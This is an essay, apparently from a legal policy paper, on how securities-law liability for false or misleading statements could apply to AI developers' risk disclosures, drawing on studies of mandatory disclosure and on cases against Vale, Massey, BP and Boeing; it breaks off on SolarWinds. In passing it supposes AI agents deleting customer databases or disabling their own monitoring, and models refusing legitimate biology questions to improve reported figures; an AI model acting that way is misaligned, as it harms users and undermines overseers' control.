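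Other courts may be less receptive. In a 2015 ruling on a suit against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future that readers wouldn't take as a report on the present. According to the Congressional Research Service, investors in *Matrixx* similarly alleged that the company had warned of possible lawsuits over Zicam when people had already filed some.

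Courts generally dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as "We are deeply committed to safety". In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court contrasted puffery with a "determinate, verifiable statement". Whether a statement is puffery depends partly on context, and regulators have sometimes won cases over industrial companies' safety statements that sounded general. Still, a developer that wanted to avoid liability could submit a filing that contained many sincere commitments and very few facts.

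Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts in 1995. In private lawsuits, a public company generally isn't liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. Even without the warnings, the plaintiff must prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so it can protect forecasts in an AI developer's later annual reports but not those in its IPO prospectus. Courts may still find that clear warnings in the prospectus kept a forecast from being misleading.

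A legislature writing an AI law would have to decide whether to protect forecasts from liability. Protecting them would encourage developers to say what they expect their next model to do, but it would also protect a company that made a confident prediction without looking into the question, as long as it attached good warnings. Any protection should cover only predictions, not statements about the present, such as whether the current model can explain how to make a toxin.

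### How the five sample sentences would fare

These predictions assume a law that copies Section 11's wording but lets a court consider harm to the public as well as to investors. They also assume someone has the right to enforce it.

"We tested the version we released" is a statement of fact, like the claim about television resolution. If the tested and released models have different fingerprints, the statement is false, even if the writer believed it. The developer would then argue that the difference was immaterial. That argument would be good if the final update only changed how the model formats dates, but poor if the released version could complete a simulated hacking attack that the tested version couldn't. In that case, the plaintiff would probably win.

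Suppose a developer states that its model scored 32% on a virology test, when the test log shows 41%. The statement is false, but the error may not be material. Human experts scored 22% on one such test, so either figure shows that the model did better than the experts. Reporting 18% when the real score was 27% would also be a nine-point error, but it would be much more likely to be material because it would hide that the model did better than the experts.

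Suppose instead that the 32% is accurate, but the developer also ran a longer test on which the model scored 50%. Publishing only the lower score looks like a half-truth, and the plaintiff would have a strong case. A developer that ran only the short test would be harder to sue, because it had no higher score to disclose. The plaintiff would have to argue that readers needed to know how little time or computing power the developer gave the model.

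**"The model may act in ways we did not intend"** would be misleading under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning if an AI agent had already deleted a customer's database. Fixing the agent before filing wouldn't necessarily change that. Deleting one database that had a good backup would probably be too minor to be material, but an agent disabling its own monitoring would probably be material even if it happened only once.

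**"Our safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests."** The developer could call this puffery, but "block nearly all" suggests a measured rate. If the developer's own tests showed a 70% block rate, the plaintiff would probably win. If they showed 96%, the developer would probably win, unless the filing defined "nearly all" as a higher rate. The hardest case is a developer that blocked 99% of ordinary users' dangerous requests but knew that skilled attackers usually got through. A court could well treat the statement as a half-truth, though the developer would argue that it described typical use.

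A developer sued for saying "We believe the model does not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack" would usually win. A later attack using the model wouldn't prove that the developer had been insincere. The plaintiff would need evidence that the company's leaders disbelieved the statement, that the company had done no serious testing, or that its own biologists had reached the opposite conclusion. One dissenting biologist on a team of ten probably wouldn't be enough.

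Without "we believe", the sentence would look like a statement of fact, which would expose the developer to more legal risk. But a court would still have to decide what "meaningfully" means, and might conclude that any reader would recognise the sentence as a judgement.

### When nobody knows the probability

Even if a plaintiff proved that the last sentence was misleading, the court would have to decide whether the error was material. Suppose the danger is an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. The *Basic* test is a weighing of factors, not a strict formula, but multiplying the two numbers shows how much depends on the probability:

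| Chance of the attack each year | Expected cost each year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion |

For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, $10 million is 0.025% of a year's sales and could easily be immaterial to investors. Many investors would want to know about $1 billion, which is 2.5% of sales.

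No available test can distinguish a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack from a 1 in 100 chance. A year without an attack is also almost no evidence for either figure, because it is 99.99% likely if the lower one is right and 99% likely if the higher one is. Ruling out the higher figure with the usual 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an attack, and developers replace their models every few months.

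Forecasters disagree too widely for a court to rely on their estimates. The middle half of forecasts for the probability of a major outbreak from any human cause in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%. For an outbreak causing $100 billion in harm, that implies an expected cost of anywhere from $5 million to $1 billion. Estimating how much one model adds to the risk would be even harder.

A court has to decide whether the missing fact would have mattered to a reader, not measure the expected cost of the attack. If a hidden test result would have raised a reader's estimate of the attack's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it would have added $10 million to the expected cost. But a court can't calculate that increase without knowing how much the test result should change the estimate, and experts disagree about that too.

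Magnitude is also a problem, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a developer worth $30 billion caused $100 billion of damage, its investors would bear at most $30 billion. A reasonable investor could ignore the other $70 billion, but it would matter to a member of the public, who might also count deaths that no company would ever pay for.

Someone who regards human extinction as an almost unlimited loss would consider any chance of it important. If the loss were $1 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million chance would have an expected loss of $1 billion. Every failed test and every email expressing concern could then be material, since each might slightly change the estimated odds. Developers would have to disclose all of them, producing the "avalanche of trivial information" that the Court feared in *TSC*.

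The plaintiff has to prove materiality, so if neither side's experts can establish the probability of the harm, the developer should win. A jury might still decide otherwise after hearing about a $100 billion attack. Developers could not predict the outcome or learn much from it about what to put in their next filing.

### Ways to repair the test

A legislature could change the reader whose view determines what is material, replace materiality with a list of required items, make developers explain their opinions, or set numerical thresholds. A list would help most with statements about model versions, evaluation scores and incidents. For an opinion about biological attacks, the legislature would need to require an explanation, because no list can settle whether the opinion is correct.

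**Naming a different reader.** The reasonable-investor standard leaves out many harms to other people. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file with the SEC, checking whether each company's risk factors had mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In half of the incidents, the company had mentioned it at neither point. Companies had disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to things like the news media, democracy or the distribution of power. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

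The study used AI models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder agreed closely with their labels on samples. It contains little direct evidence about catastrophes, which are mostly absent from incident records, but it supports the distinction between financial materiality (importance to investors) and impact materiality (importance to the people affected). A law for AI risk filings could adopt impact materiality by defining information as material if a reasonable member of the public would consider it important.

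Materiality would be much less predictable if it were judged by what matters to the public rather than to investors. When a company reveals bad news, the change in its share price offers some evidence of how much investors care, but no price shows how much the public cares. Reasonable people also disagree enormously about remote catastrophes. California's AI disclosure law prohibits "materially" false statements without specifying whose judgment determines materiality, which leaves that choice to the courts.

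Judging materiality from a regulator's point of view might be more workable. A fact would be material if it would probably lead the agency to inspect the developer, demand safeguards or delay a release. Courts already do something similar in cases about fraud against the government. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. But a developer's duties would change with the agency's priorities, and courts would have no record to consult if the agency had never acted on a risk filing.

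Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make these harms financially material by holding companies accountable for them. Larger fines would give investors a reason to care about harm to outsiders, so materiality could still be judged by what matters to a reasonable investor. This approach wouldn't work well for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

Instead of relying on a materiality test, the law could require developers to report every dangerous-capability test they ran, the model version and settings used in each, and every serious incident. Leaving out an item would be a violation whether or not a court thought it important. Developers would know what to report, and those that stayed silent would lose the protection that *Macquarie* gives to pure omissions under Rule 10b-5.

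The SEC has so far relied mainly on materiality for AI disclosure. Most AI announcements on Form 8-K appear under a voluntary catch-all heading, which suggests to Jia that companies are unsure how to apply the materiality standard. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance, to be fitted into existing rules, under which companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and products. None of these items would require a developer to report a dangerous-capability test.

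A list would miss any danger that nobody had thought of when officials wrote it, so the law would still need a general duty to report other material facts. It would also turn trivial mistakes into violations, such as reporting a score of 31.2% as 32.1%. Penalties would therefore have to depend on seriousness, and courts would still have to judge materiality when setting fines. Long lists also encourage routine answers. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures became less predictive of later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include them regardless of their exposure.

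**Requiring the basis and uncertainty of each opinion.** A developer would have to explain why it believed that its model didn't meaningfully raise the risk of an attack. The filing might say:

> Six biologists spent a total of 200 hours reviewing the model. Four thought it gave a novice little help, and two disagreed. We have not run a laboratory trial. Our estimates of the added yearly risk of an attack range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 5,000.

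An investigator could check the number of biologists, the hours, the disagreement and the missing trial. If the filing reported two biologists when there were four, it would contain a false supporting fact, which is much easier to prove than an insincere opinion. Readers would also see that the developer's highest estimate is 200 times its lowest. An investigator could find out whether the developer had made those estimates, though nobody could prove either one correct.

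Requiring specifics is probably the most useful way to fix statements of opinion, but it would give honest developers more ways to make a mistake. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, found that most
 commonly, companies' disclosures about AI risk were general or ambiguous. It lists fear of liability for specific statements as one possible explanation, alongside companies' lack of expertise or data. Requiring specifics would address the fear of liability but not the lack of expertise or data.

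Companies could also respond by keeping disagreement off the record. A manager who knows that the filing must count dissenters may choose reviewers who tend to agree, or settle disagreements in unrecorded conversations. The law would need to protect staff who put objections in writing, and perhaps let some of them send their views directly to the regulator.

A developer could comply with a disclosure law so thoroughly that it would be almost impossible to sue. The Court said in *Omnicare* that a company can avoid liability for omissions by disclosing the basis of an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. A developer that truthfully reported very thin evidence for its opinion would therefore not be liable under a disclosure law, even if the opinion proved disastrously wrong. To hold the developer liable in that case, the law would have to require better evidence or impose liability for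 the harm itself.

A law could set fixed thresholds for disclosure, such as requiring a report whenever an incident caused more than $1 million in damage or outside testers got past a safeguard within 40 hours. Developers could then comply without guessing what a judge would consider important. The Supreme Court rejected fixed lines in *Basic* and *Matrixx*, but it was interpreting a general standard, and Congress can write a more specific one.

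The Court's reasoning in *Basic* still applies, though. It said that a rule treating one fact as always decisive would cover too much or too little. An incident that did $900,000 of damage could be a more serious warning than one that did $2 million. Accountants have a similar rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% may be immaterial. SEC staff warned in 1999 that companies can't rely on it alone, because a small error can hide something important, such as a loss or a crime.

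Thresholds also encourage developers to stay just below them. A company required to report if testers succeeded within 40 hours could stop testing after 39, unless the law also set the length of the test.

Fixed reporting thresholds work only for quantities that companies can measure in time to report them. A duty to report any yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 would depend on the same unknown probability as the materiality test in *Basic v. Levinson*. A duty to report when a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory would at least depend on something measurable, but a trial large enough to detect the doubling would usually finish long after the model's release.

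## Measured effects of mandatory disclosure in other fields

Researchers have measured what changed after lawmakers required disclosure from mine owners, restaurants, heart surgeons and companies that sell shares. The best evidence that disclosure improved safety comes from mines, where companies had to report past events. Researchers know much less about the effect of liability for false statements, because legislatures usually introduce it together with the duty to disclose.

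### New shares before and after the 1933 Act

George Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) was an early attempt to measure the effect of registration. Stigler compared large new issues of industrial shares from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955, and followed each for five years. In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. He concluded that registration had done little for investors. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that his data contained errors and that the corrected figures favored the later period.

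Average returns are a poor measure of how well informed buyers were. Suppose investors pay $10 a share in each of ten companies, and the shares turn out to be worth $5 in five of them and $15 in the other five. The average return is zero, although every price was wrong by $5. If investors had been able to tell the companies apart from a good prospectus, they would have paid $5 and $15, and no share would have gained or lost much. Better information should therefore narrow the spread of returns even if it doesn't change the average.

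In *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information and the Performance of New Issues* (1989), Carol Simon compared shares issued before and after the Act, between 1926 and 1939. Market-adjusted returns varied significantly less after the law took effect. Average returns improved mainly for young companies whose shares traded outside the New York Stock Exchange. Buyers had badly overpaid for those shares before 1933, whereas the exchange seems to have already protected its investors fairly well.

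The spread could also have narrowed because the riskiest companies stopped selling shares to the public. That would have spared some investors a loss but kept others out of a good investment.

Neither study can separate the effects of disclosure from those of liability. The 1933 Act introduced the compulsory prospectus, government review and Section 11 all at once, and another law that year split commercial banks from investment banks. If investors did become better informed, any of these changes might have been the reason.

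### Later rules for companies already trading

George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) comes closer to isolating the effect of disclosure. The 1934 Act made companies on the New York Stock Exchange publish their sales, which more than a third of those he studied had not been doing. Benston compared these companies with those that already published their sales, and found no notable difference in how the law affected returns or risk. The Act's liability rules began to apply to both groups at the same time, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of publishing sales. It gives little reason to think that the sales figures helped investors, who could often see a company's profits already, and it provides almost no evidence about liability.

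The most favorable evidence comes from 1964, when Congress extended regular reporting to large companies whose shares traded through dealers instead of on an exchange ("over the counter"). *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, compares these companies with similar ones on the exchanges, which already had to report. The shares of the most affected companies rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the bill's proposal to the date it took effect, the extra gain was between 11.5% and 22.1%.

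The smaller figure is more convincing because it covers a few weeks rather than many months, which leaves less time for unrelated news to affect prices. Investors could already sue these companies for fraud, and the amendments did not extend Section 11, so new liability is unlikely to explain much of the gain. However, the companies also became subject to rules on shareholder votes and insider trading, so some of the gain may have been money that insiders would otherwise have taken from other shareholders.

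All four studies measure benefits to investors. A law that made managers more loyal to shareholders would raise share prices even if it did nothing for people the company's products might injure.

### How companies protect themselves from Section 11

Hanley and Hoberg (2011), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, studied liability more directly by examining 1,623 companies that went public between 1997 and 2005. Investors later sued 165 of them over their disclosures, including 74 under Section 11.

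A company going public files a draft prospectus, hears from investors for about three months and then sets a price. If the proposed price changes a lot during those months, investors have probably told the company something important. Hanley and Hoberg used software to measure how much each company rewrote its prospectus in that time. They treated a large price change with little rewriting as a sign that the company might have left out something material.

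Companies that rewrote more were less likely to face a lawsuit of any kind. Underpricing, or selling shares for less than they will fetch on the market, did not prevent lawsuits in general, but it made a Section 11 claim less likely among companies that were sued. This is because Section 11 damages are measured from the offering price. The average share in the study rose 38% on its first day, so a share sold at $20 would have traded at $27.60 and would then have had to fall by more than a quarter before anyone could claim a loss.

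Companies mostly disclosed the bad news they received in these three months but were more inclined to withhold good news, because it might help a rival. Established companies often do the opposite. Hanley and Hoberg suggest that SEC review, investors' right to sue and the underwriter's exposure to lawsuits may explain the difference. This is encouraging for a law on AI risk filings, but every company in the study faced Section 11, so nobody knows what they would have disclosed without it. Companies that rewrite their prospectuses thoroughly may also be more careful in other ways that help them avoid lawsuits.

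A Section 11 suit over one offering cost its lead underwriter an estimated $131 million in new share sales the following year. Suits that neither used Section 11 nor named the underwriter had no measurable effect on the underwriter's business.

An AI developer might also try to reduce the damages it would owe without disclosing more. If the law entitled customers to compensation, for instance, the developer could cap their claims by contract, unless the law made such terms void.

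### How often investors use the law

Investors bring few Section 11 cases compared with ordinary fraud claims. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts lawsuits under the 1933 Act, most of which include Section 11 claims, in federal and state courts:

| Year | Class actions under the 1933 Act |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 29 |
| 2018 | 51 |
| 2019 | 69 |
| 2020 | 47 |
| 2021 | 37 |
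| 2022 | 64 |
| 2023 | 32 |
| 2024 | 22 |
| 2025 | 24 |
| 2026, first half | 11 |

The 11 cases in the first half of 2026 were about 9% of all new securities class actions. Another 106 relied only on Section 10(b), the part of the 1934 Act that authorizes Rule 10b-5. Fifteen lawsuits concerned AI, nearly as many as in all of 2025, but only one included a Section 11 claim.

A low number of lawsuits doesn't show that registration statements are honest. The number depends on how many companies have recently sold shares and whether prices have fallen since. A false statement that nobody has discovered, or that hasn't yet cost investors anything, produces no lawsuit.

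Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports that the number and value of settlements rose in the first half of the year. By July, their total value was on course to exceed the total for each of the previous five years, according to *Securities Class Actions* (2026). These figures cover securities class actions in general, so Section 11 claims may account for little of the increase.

Settlements also leave open whether a statement was false. Three securities class actions reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, the first to do so since 2024. Cornerstone Research notes that no earlier year since 2009 had more than one trial. If cases over AI risk filings followed the same pattern, developers could pay large sums for years before a court explained what "no meaningful increase in risk" means.

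### When everyone gives the same warning

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), by John Campbell and colleagues, examined the risk factors that companies disclosed in the first years after the SEC required them in annual reports. Companies that faced greater risks wrote more about them and devoted more words to the kinds of risk that affected them most, which is evidence against the common criticism that risk factors are boilerplate. Investors seemed to learn from the disclosures, since companies with longer ones had more volatile shares afterwards and their share prices reflected the disclosed risks.

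The studies of risk-factor disclosures compare companies that nearly all had to include them, so they cannot show what investors would have known without the rule. They do suggest that a warning can be informative when companies at greater risk say more than others.

Cybersecurity warnings became less informative after 2011, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. Official guidance can have this effect by leading more companies to include a warning. Suppose hackers will breach 20 of 100 companies next year. At first only 30 companies warn of a breach, and 12 of them suffer one. A reader can infer a 40% risk for a company that warns and about 11% for one that doesn't. If official guidance then leads all 100 to include the warning, every warning is still true, but the reader can infer only the 20% average for each company.

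A law that required every AI developer to discuss biological weapons could have the same effect, unless it also required details that differ between developers, such as the hours they spent testing.

### Mine safety records

A 2017 study of American mines by Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett is among the most directly relevant to whether disclosure to investors can protect other people. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required public companies that own mines to include their safety records in their annual and quarterly reports. If a government inspector issues an "imminent danger order", the company must announce it on Form 8-K.

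The Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners that file with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their filings. The mine safety regulator already published these records on its website, so the law gave the public almost no new information, but it put the records where investors would see them. Researchers compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC to mines whose owners did not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the rule led to about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries. Productivity fell by 0.9%, presumably because working more safely takes time.

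Investors' reactions help explain the improvement. When a company reported an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds' ownership of its shares fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. The typical share price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse if the company had filed a Form 8-K.

Mines report their own injuries, so some of the fall could in theory be underreporting. But inspectors issue the citations, and those fell by a similar amount. The law's effect is harder to separate from that of an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 people in April 2010, three months before the law passed. The mine belonged to a public company, and the disaster may have put more pressure on other public companies than on private ones.

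Dangerous work may also have moved from public mines to private ones. *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021), a review of research on social and environmental disclosure, notes that companies covered by the rule were more likely than others to shut dangerous mines. Suppose public and private mines each had 100 injuries a year, and work that caused five of them moved from public mines to private ones. Public mines would then have 95 injuries and private mines 105. A comparison of the two would attribute the gap of ten to the law, although the total number of injuries had not changed.

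Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objects that a safety rule limited to SEC-registered companies is too narrow to make mining safe. She also thinks that using securities law for social goals stretches the concept of materiality too far. Her first objection would apply to a rule that covered only AI developers with public shareholders. A separate AI statute could avoid both objections by covering private developers and setting its own reporting requirements.

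The mine study is still weak evidence about the effect of liability for false statements, because companies had little opportunity to lie. A company must report each mine separately under its government identification number, as Ogletree Deakins explains, so anyone could compare the filing with the regulator's records. Readers would have no such public record to check an AI developer's account of its own tests against.

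### Emissions and other counts

Studies of pollution had similar results to the mine study. Christensen and colleagues describe a 2010 rule that required thousands of American factories and other facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The facilities in one study then cut their emissions by 7.9%. Three studies of a similar British rule for listed companies estimate cuts of 10% to 18%. One reason seems to be that managers could compare their emissions with their competitors' for the first time.

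Publicity about one company can also change how others behave. When the US government sent local newspapers press releases about workplace safety violations, other firms nearby complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries.

Some companies ignore disclosure rules, though. SEC rules require companies to report certain environmental penalties, but the review cites a study that found a 72% rate of noncompliance. The penalties came from another federal agency, so the SEC could have checked. A duty to disclose AI incidents would be harder to enforce, because the developer may hold the only evidence of an incident.

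The same review warns that most of these rules covered a few specific items, so their results may not apply to a broad duty to report on everything a company does.

### Restaurant grades

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County began issuing A, B and C cards in January 1998, after a hidden-camera television report on dirty kitchens, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display them. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, that an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

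*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more years of hospital records and did not find the health benefit that the original study had attributed to Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck southern California before grading began. The original study covered only 1995 to 1999 and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, so the end of the outbreak appeared to be an effect of the cards. The same method showed nearly the same "effect" in other southern counties, none of which had changed their restaurant grading.

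In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. But they acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the fairer comparison because those counties went through the same outbreak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's findings on scores and revenue, which may well be right.

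By then, nearly 30 places around the world had adopted restaurant grades since the original study. Officials or commentators had cited the study's finding on illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Higher restaurant inspection scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner. *Fudging the Nudge*, by Daniel Ho, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. The Transparency Policy Project summarizes its findings as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York. An evaluator whose score could delay the release of an AI model would face similar pressure to score generously.

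Customers respond to bad grades that they see while choosing a restaurant. In San Francisco, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A pop-up alert for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

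In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon can often see risks that are not in the official data. Turning away a patient with such risks improves the surgeon's published record.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in two states that published hospital report cards with those elsewhere, before and after publication began. Bypass operations shifted toward healthier patients. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, which was a benefit, but sicker patients had worse outcomes and the overall cost of care rose. Ho and colleagues summarize the finding as a fall in social welfare. The study covers only the first few years of the report cards, so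 it cannot rule out later improvements as hospitals learned from the figures.

An AI developer could respond to disclosure in a similar way. If its filing had to state how often the model gave dangerous biological advice, the easiest way to improve the figure would be to have the model refuse most questions about biology. Vaccine researchers would then lose a useful tool. A law could discourage this by also requiring developers to report how often their models refuse legitimate requests. Similarly, a hospital's record would be more informative if it included the patients the hospital turned away.

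### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Disclosure worked best when companies reported countable events, in comparable units, to readers who could act on them. Christensen and colleagues draw similar conditions from the research on environmental and social reporting. The rules must be specific and well enforced, poor performers must not already be disclosing their bad results, and readers must understand the information well enough to pressure a company.

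| What a developer reports | Can an outsider count it? | Can readers compare developers? | Who could act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Yes, if the law defines them and requires logs | Yes, after adjusting for how much people use each model | Customers, insurers and regulators |
| Scores on dangerous-capability tests | Yes, with access to the test log | Only if developers use the same test and settings | Mainly regulators |
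| An opinion about catastrophic risk | No | No | A regulator willing to act on a judgment |

AI incidents are the nearest equivalent of mining injuries, but there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found that public databases use different definitions and that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of incidents. A law could set a definition by listing events such as an agent deleting a customer's data or someone stealing a model's weights.

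Published counts have already influenced some AI companies. The same paper cites a study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. However, errors are easy to count, and an auditor could test those systems without the companies' help.

Raw incident counts can mislead because some models are used more than others. If one developer reports 40 incidents in 800 million hours of use and another reports 10 in 50 million hours, the second has four times the rate. Developers would therefore also have to report usage. Comparing rates would still be unfair if one model mostly answered homework questions while the other ran companies' computer systems, much as it is unfair to compare surgeons without considering how sick their patients were.

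**Readers who can act.** A diner can choose another restaurant, a mutual fund can sell its shares in a dangerous mine, and a business could switch to an AI model that deletes fewer databases. People who might die in an attack planned with a model they have never used have no such choice. The mine study is somewhat encouraging, because investors' reactions protected workers who took no part in the share sales. But those investors could react to frequent citations and injuries, while a developer whose model poses a small chance of a catastrophe may have a spotless record before it happens.

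A disclosure law's effect is also hard to measure when the disasters it targets are rare. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had this problem with food poisoning, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a law had halved the rate of some kind of AI incident, researchers would need about 45 incidents before the law and 23 after it. Collecting those records would take about two years if such incidents happened 50 times a year before the law, and about 900 years if they happened once a decade.

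## Cases over false statements about technical safety

Mining, oil and aircraft companies have been sued over assurances to the public that dangerous technology was safe, and those lawsuits are the closest precedents for a case over a false statement about AI risk. In the five industrial and software cases below, nobody sued over the statements until people had died or hackers had broken in.

### Vale's dam certificates

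Vale, a Brazilian company and one of the world's largest iron ore producers, kept mining waste behind a dam at Brumadinho. It told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" in evaluating dam safety and that all its dams had certificates of stability. In January 2019 the dam collapsed, killing 270 people, and Vale lost more than $4 billion in market value.

The SEC (2022) sued Vale more than three years later, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits since 2016, obtained fraudulent certificates and known for years that the dam didn't meet international standards. Engineers measure a dam's stability with a factor of safety, the strength of the structure divided by the load on it, so a dam at 1.0 is on the verge of failing. A widely used minimum for the kind of failure that occurred at Brumadinho was 1.3, but the auditors who certified the dam in 2018 had calculated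 1.09.

Nobody could have predicted in 2018 whether or when the dam would collapse, but the SEC didn't need to prove either, because engineers had already agreed on a numerical threshold for acceptable dams. AI developers have no such threshold for catastrophic risk.

In March 2023 Vale agreed to pay a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in profits and interest, according to the SEC. The total is about 1.4% of the fall in Vale's market value, and it is small compared with the $1 billion or more that Vale raised from US bond investors while allegedly hiding the danger.

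### Massey's injury figures

Massey Energy told investors that safety came first at its coal mines, and cited an injury rate below the industry average as evidence. After the explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010, federal investigators found that supervisors had recorded hazards in an internal production book and left them out of the official book that inspectors read. An audit found that the mine had about twice as many accidents in 2009 as it reported.

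Investors sued within weeks. A federal court refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, settled it in 2013 for $265 million.

Prosecutors had less success with a vaguer statement. Days after the explosion, Massey told investors that it did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with the rules at all times. In 2015 a jury convicted its former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, but acquitted him of lying to investors and the SEC. The higher standard of proof in criminal trials may partly explain the acquittal, but it is also hard to prove that a company was not striving to comply.

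### BP before and after the spill

BP's refinery in Texas City exploded in 2005, killing 15 workers. Over the next five years, BP told investors about its progress in process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks) and about a new safety management system. In April 2010, Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people.

Investors alleged that BP had overstated how much of its business the new system covered, because the system did not cover leased rigs like Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Houston dismissed many of their other allegations but let them pursue this one. Someone with BP's internal rules could check its claim about coverage, which they could not do with a general commitment to safety.

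Investors who had bought before the spill sought damages for the accident's full effect on the share price, on the theory that they would never have bought if they had known the true risk. If honest statements would have lowered the price of a $60 share to $58, and the accident then took it to $30, this theory would compensate them for the fall to $30, not just the $2 they had overpaid. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused to let them sue as a class on this theory, because some of them might have accepted the extra risk and bought anyway.

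The same difficulty would arise with AI, because a lie that hides a small chance of disaster inflates the share price only a little. Damages under Rule 10b-5 may therefore be small even when the disaster is enormous. Section 11 is more favorable to buyers because it puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

BP also made a false statement about a quantity, and it paid far more for it. After the explosion, it told investors the well was leaking about 5,000 barrels of oil a day. Its internal estimates were as high as 146,000, and a government team later estimated 52,700 to 62,200. BP paid $525 million to settle with the SEC in 2012 and $175 million to investors who had bought shares in the weeks after the explosion. Its earlier statements about process safety never led to a class settlement.

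### Boeing between two crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after MCAS, an automatic flight control function, repeatedly pushed its nose down. A month later Boeing issued a press release, which its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, edited and approved. In it, Boeing assured the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" and picked out facts pointing to pilot error and poor maintenance from an Indonesian government report.

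By then, according to the SEC (2022), an internal safety review had concluded that MCAS posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had begun to redesign it. The press release mentioned neither fact. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346. Six weeks later Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through the plane's certification, although he knew of information that called parts of the process into question.

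In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, about 0.3% of its revenue that year, and Muilenburg agreed to pay $1 million. The SEC found both negligent, which did not require proving that either meant to deceive anyone. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

A company would normally defend "as safe as any airplane" as opinion or puffery. The SEC could challenge Boeing's claim because the company's own reviewers had already reached a specific conclusion that cast doubt on it. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it called a model its safest yet after its safety team had recorded that the model's attempts to disable monitoring were a serious safety issue.

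The first press release is also the clearest example here of a false statement that might have cost lives by going uncorrected. If Boeing had disclosed the review's finding in November 2018, more airlines or regulators might have grounded the plane before the second crash. AI developers will probably face the same choice about whether to disclose what they know after a first serious incident, when they know more about the cause than anyone else.

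### SolarWinds' security statement

SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, published a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password rules, access controls, and methods for writing secure code. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to its Orion product, giving them potential access to thousands of customers. Experts widely attribute the attack to Russian intelligence.

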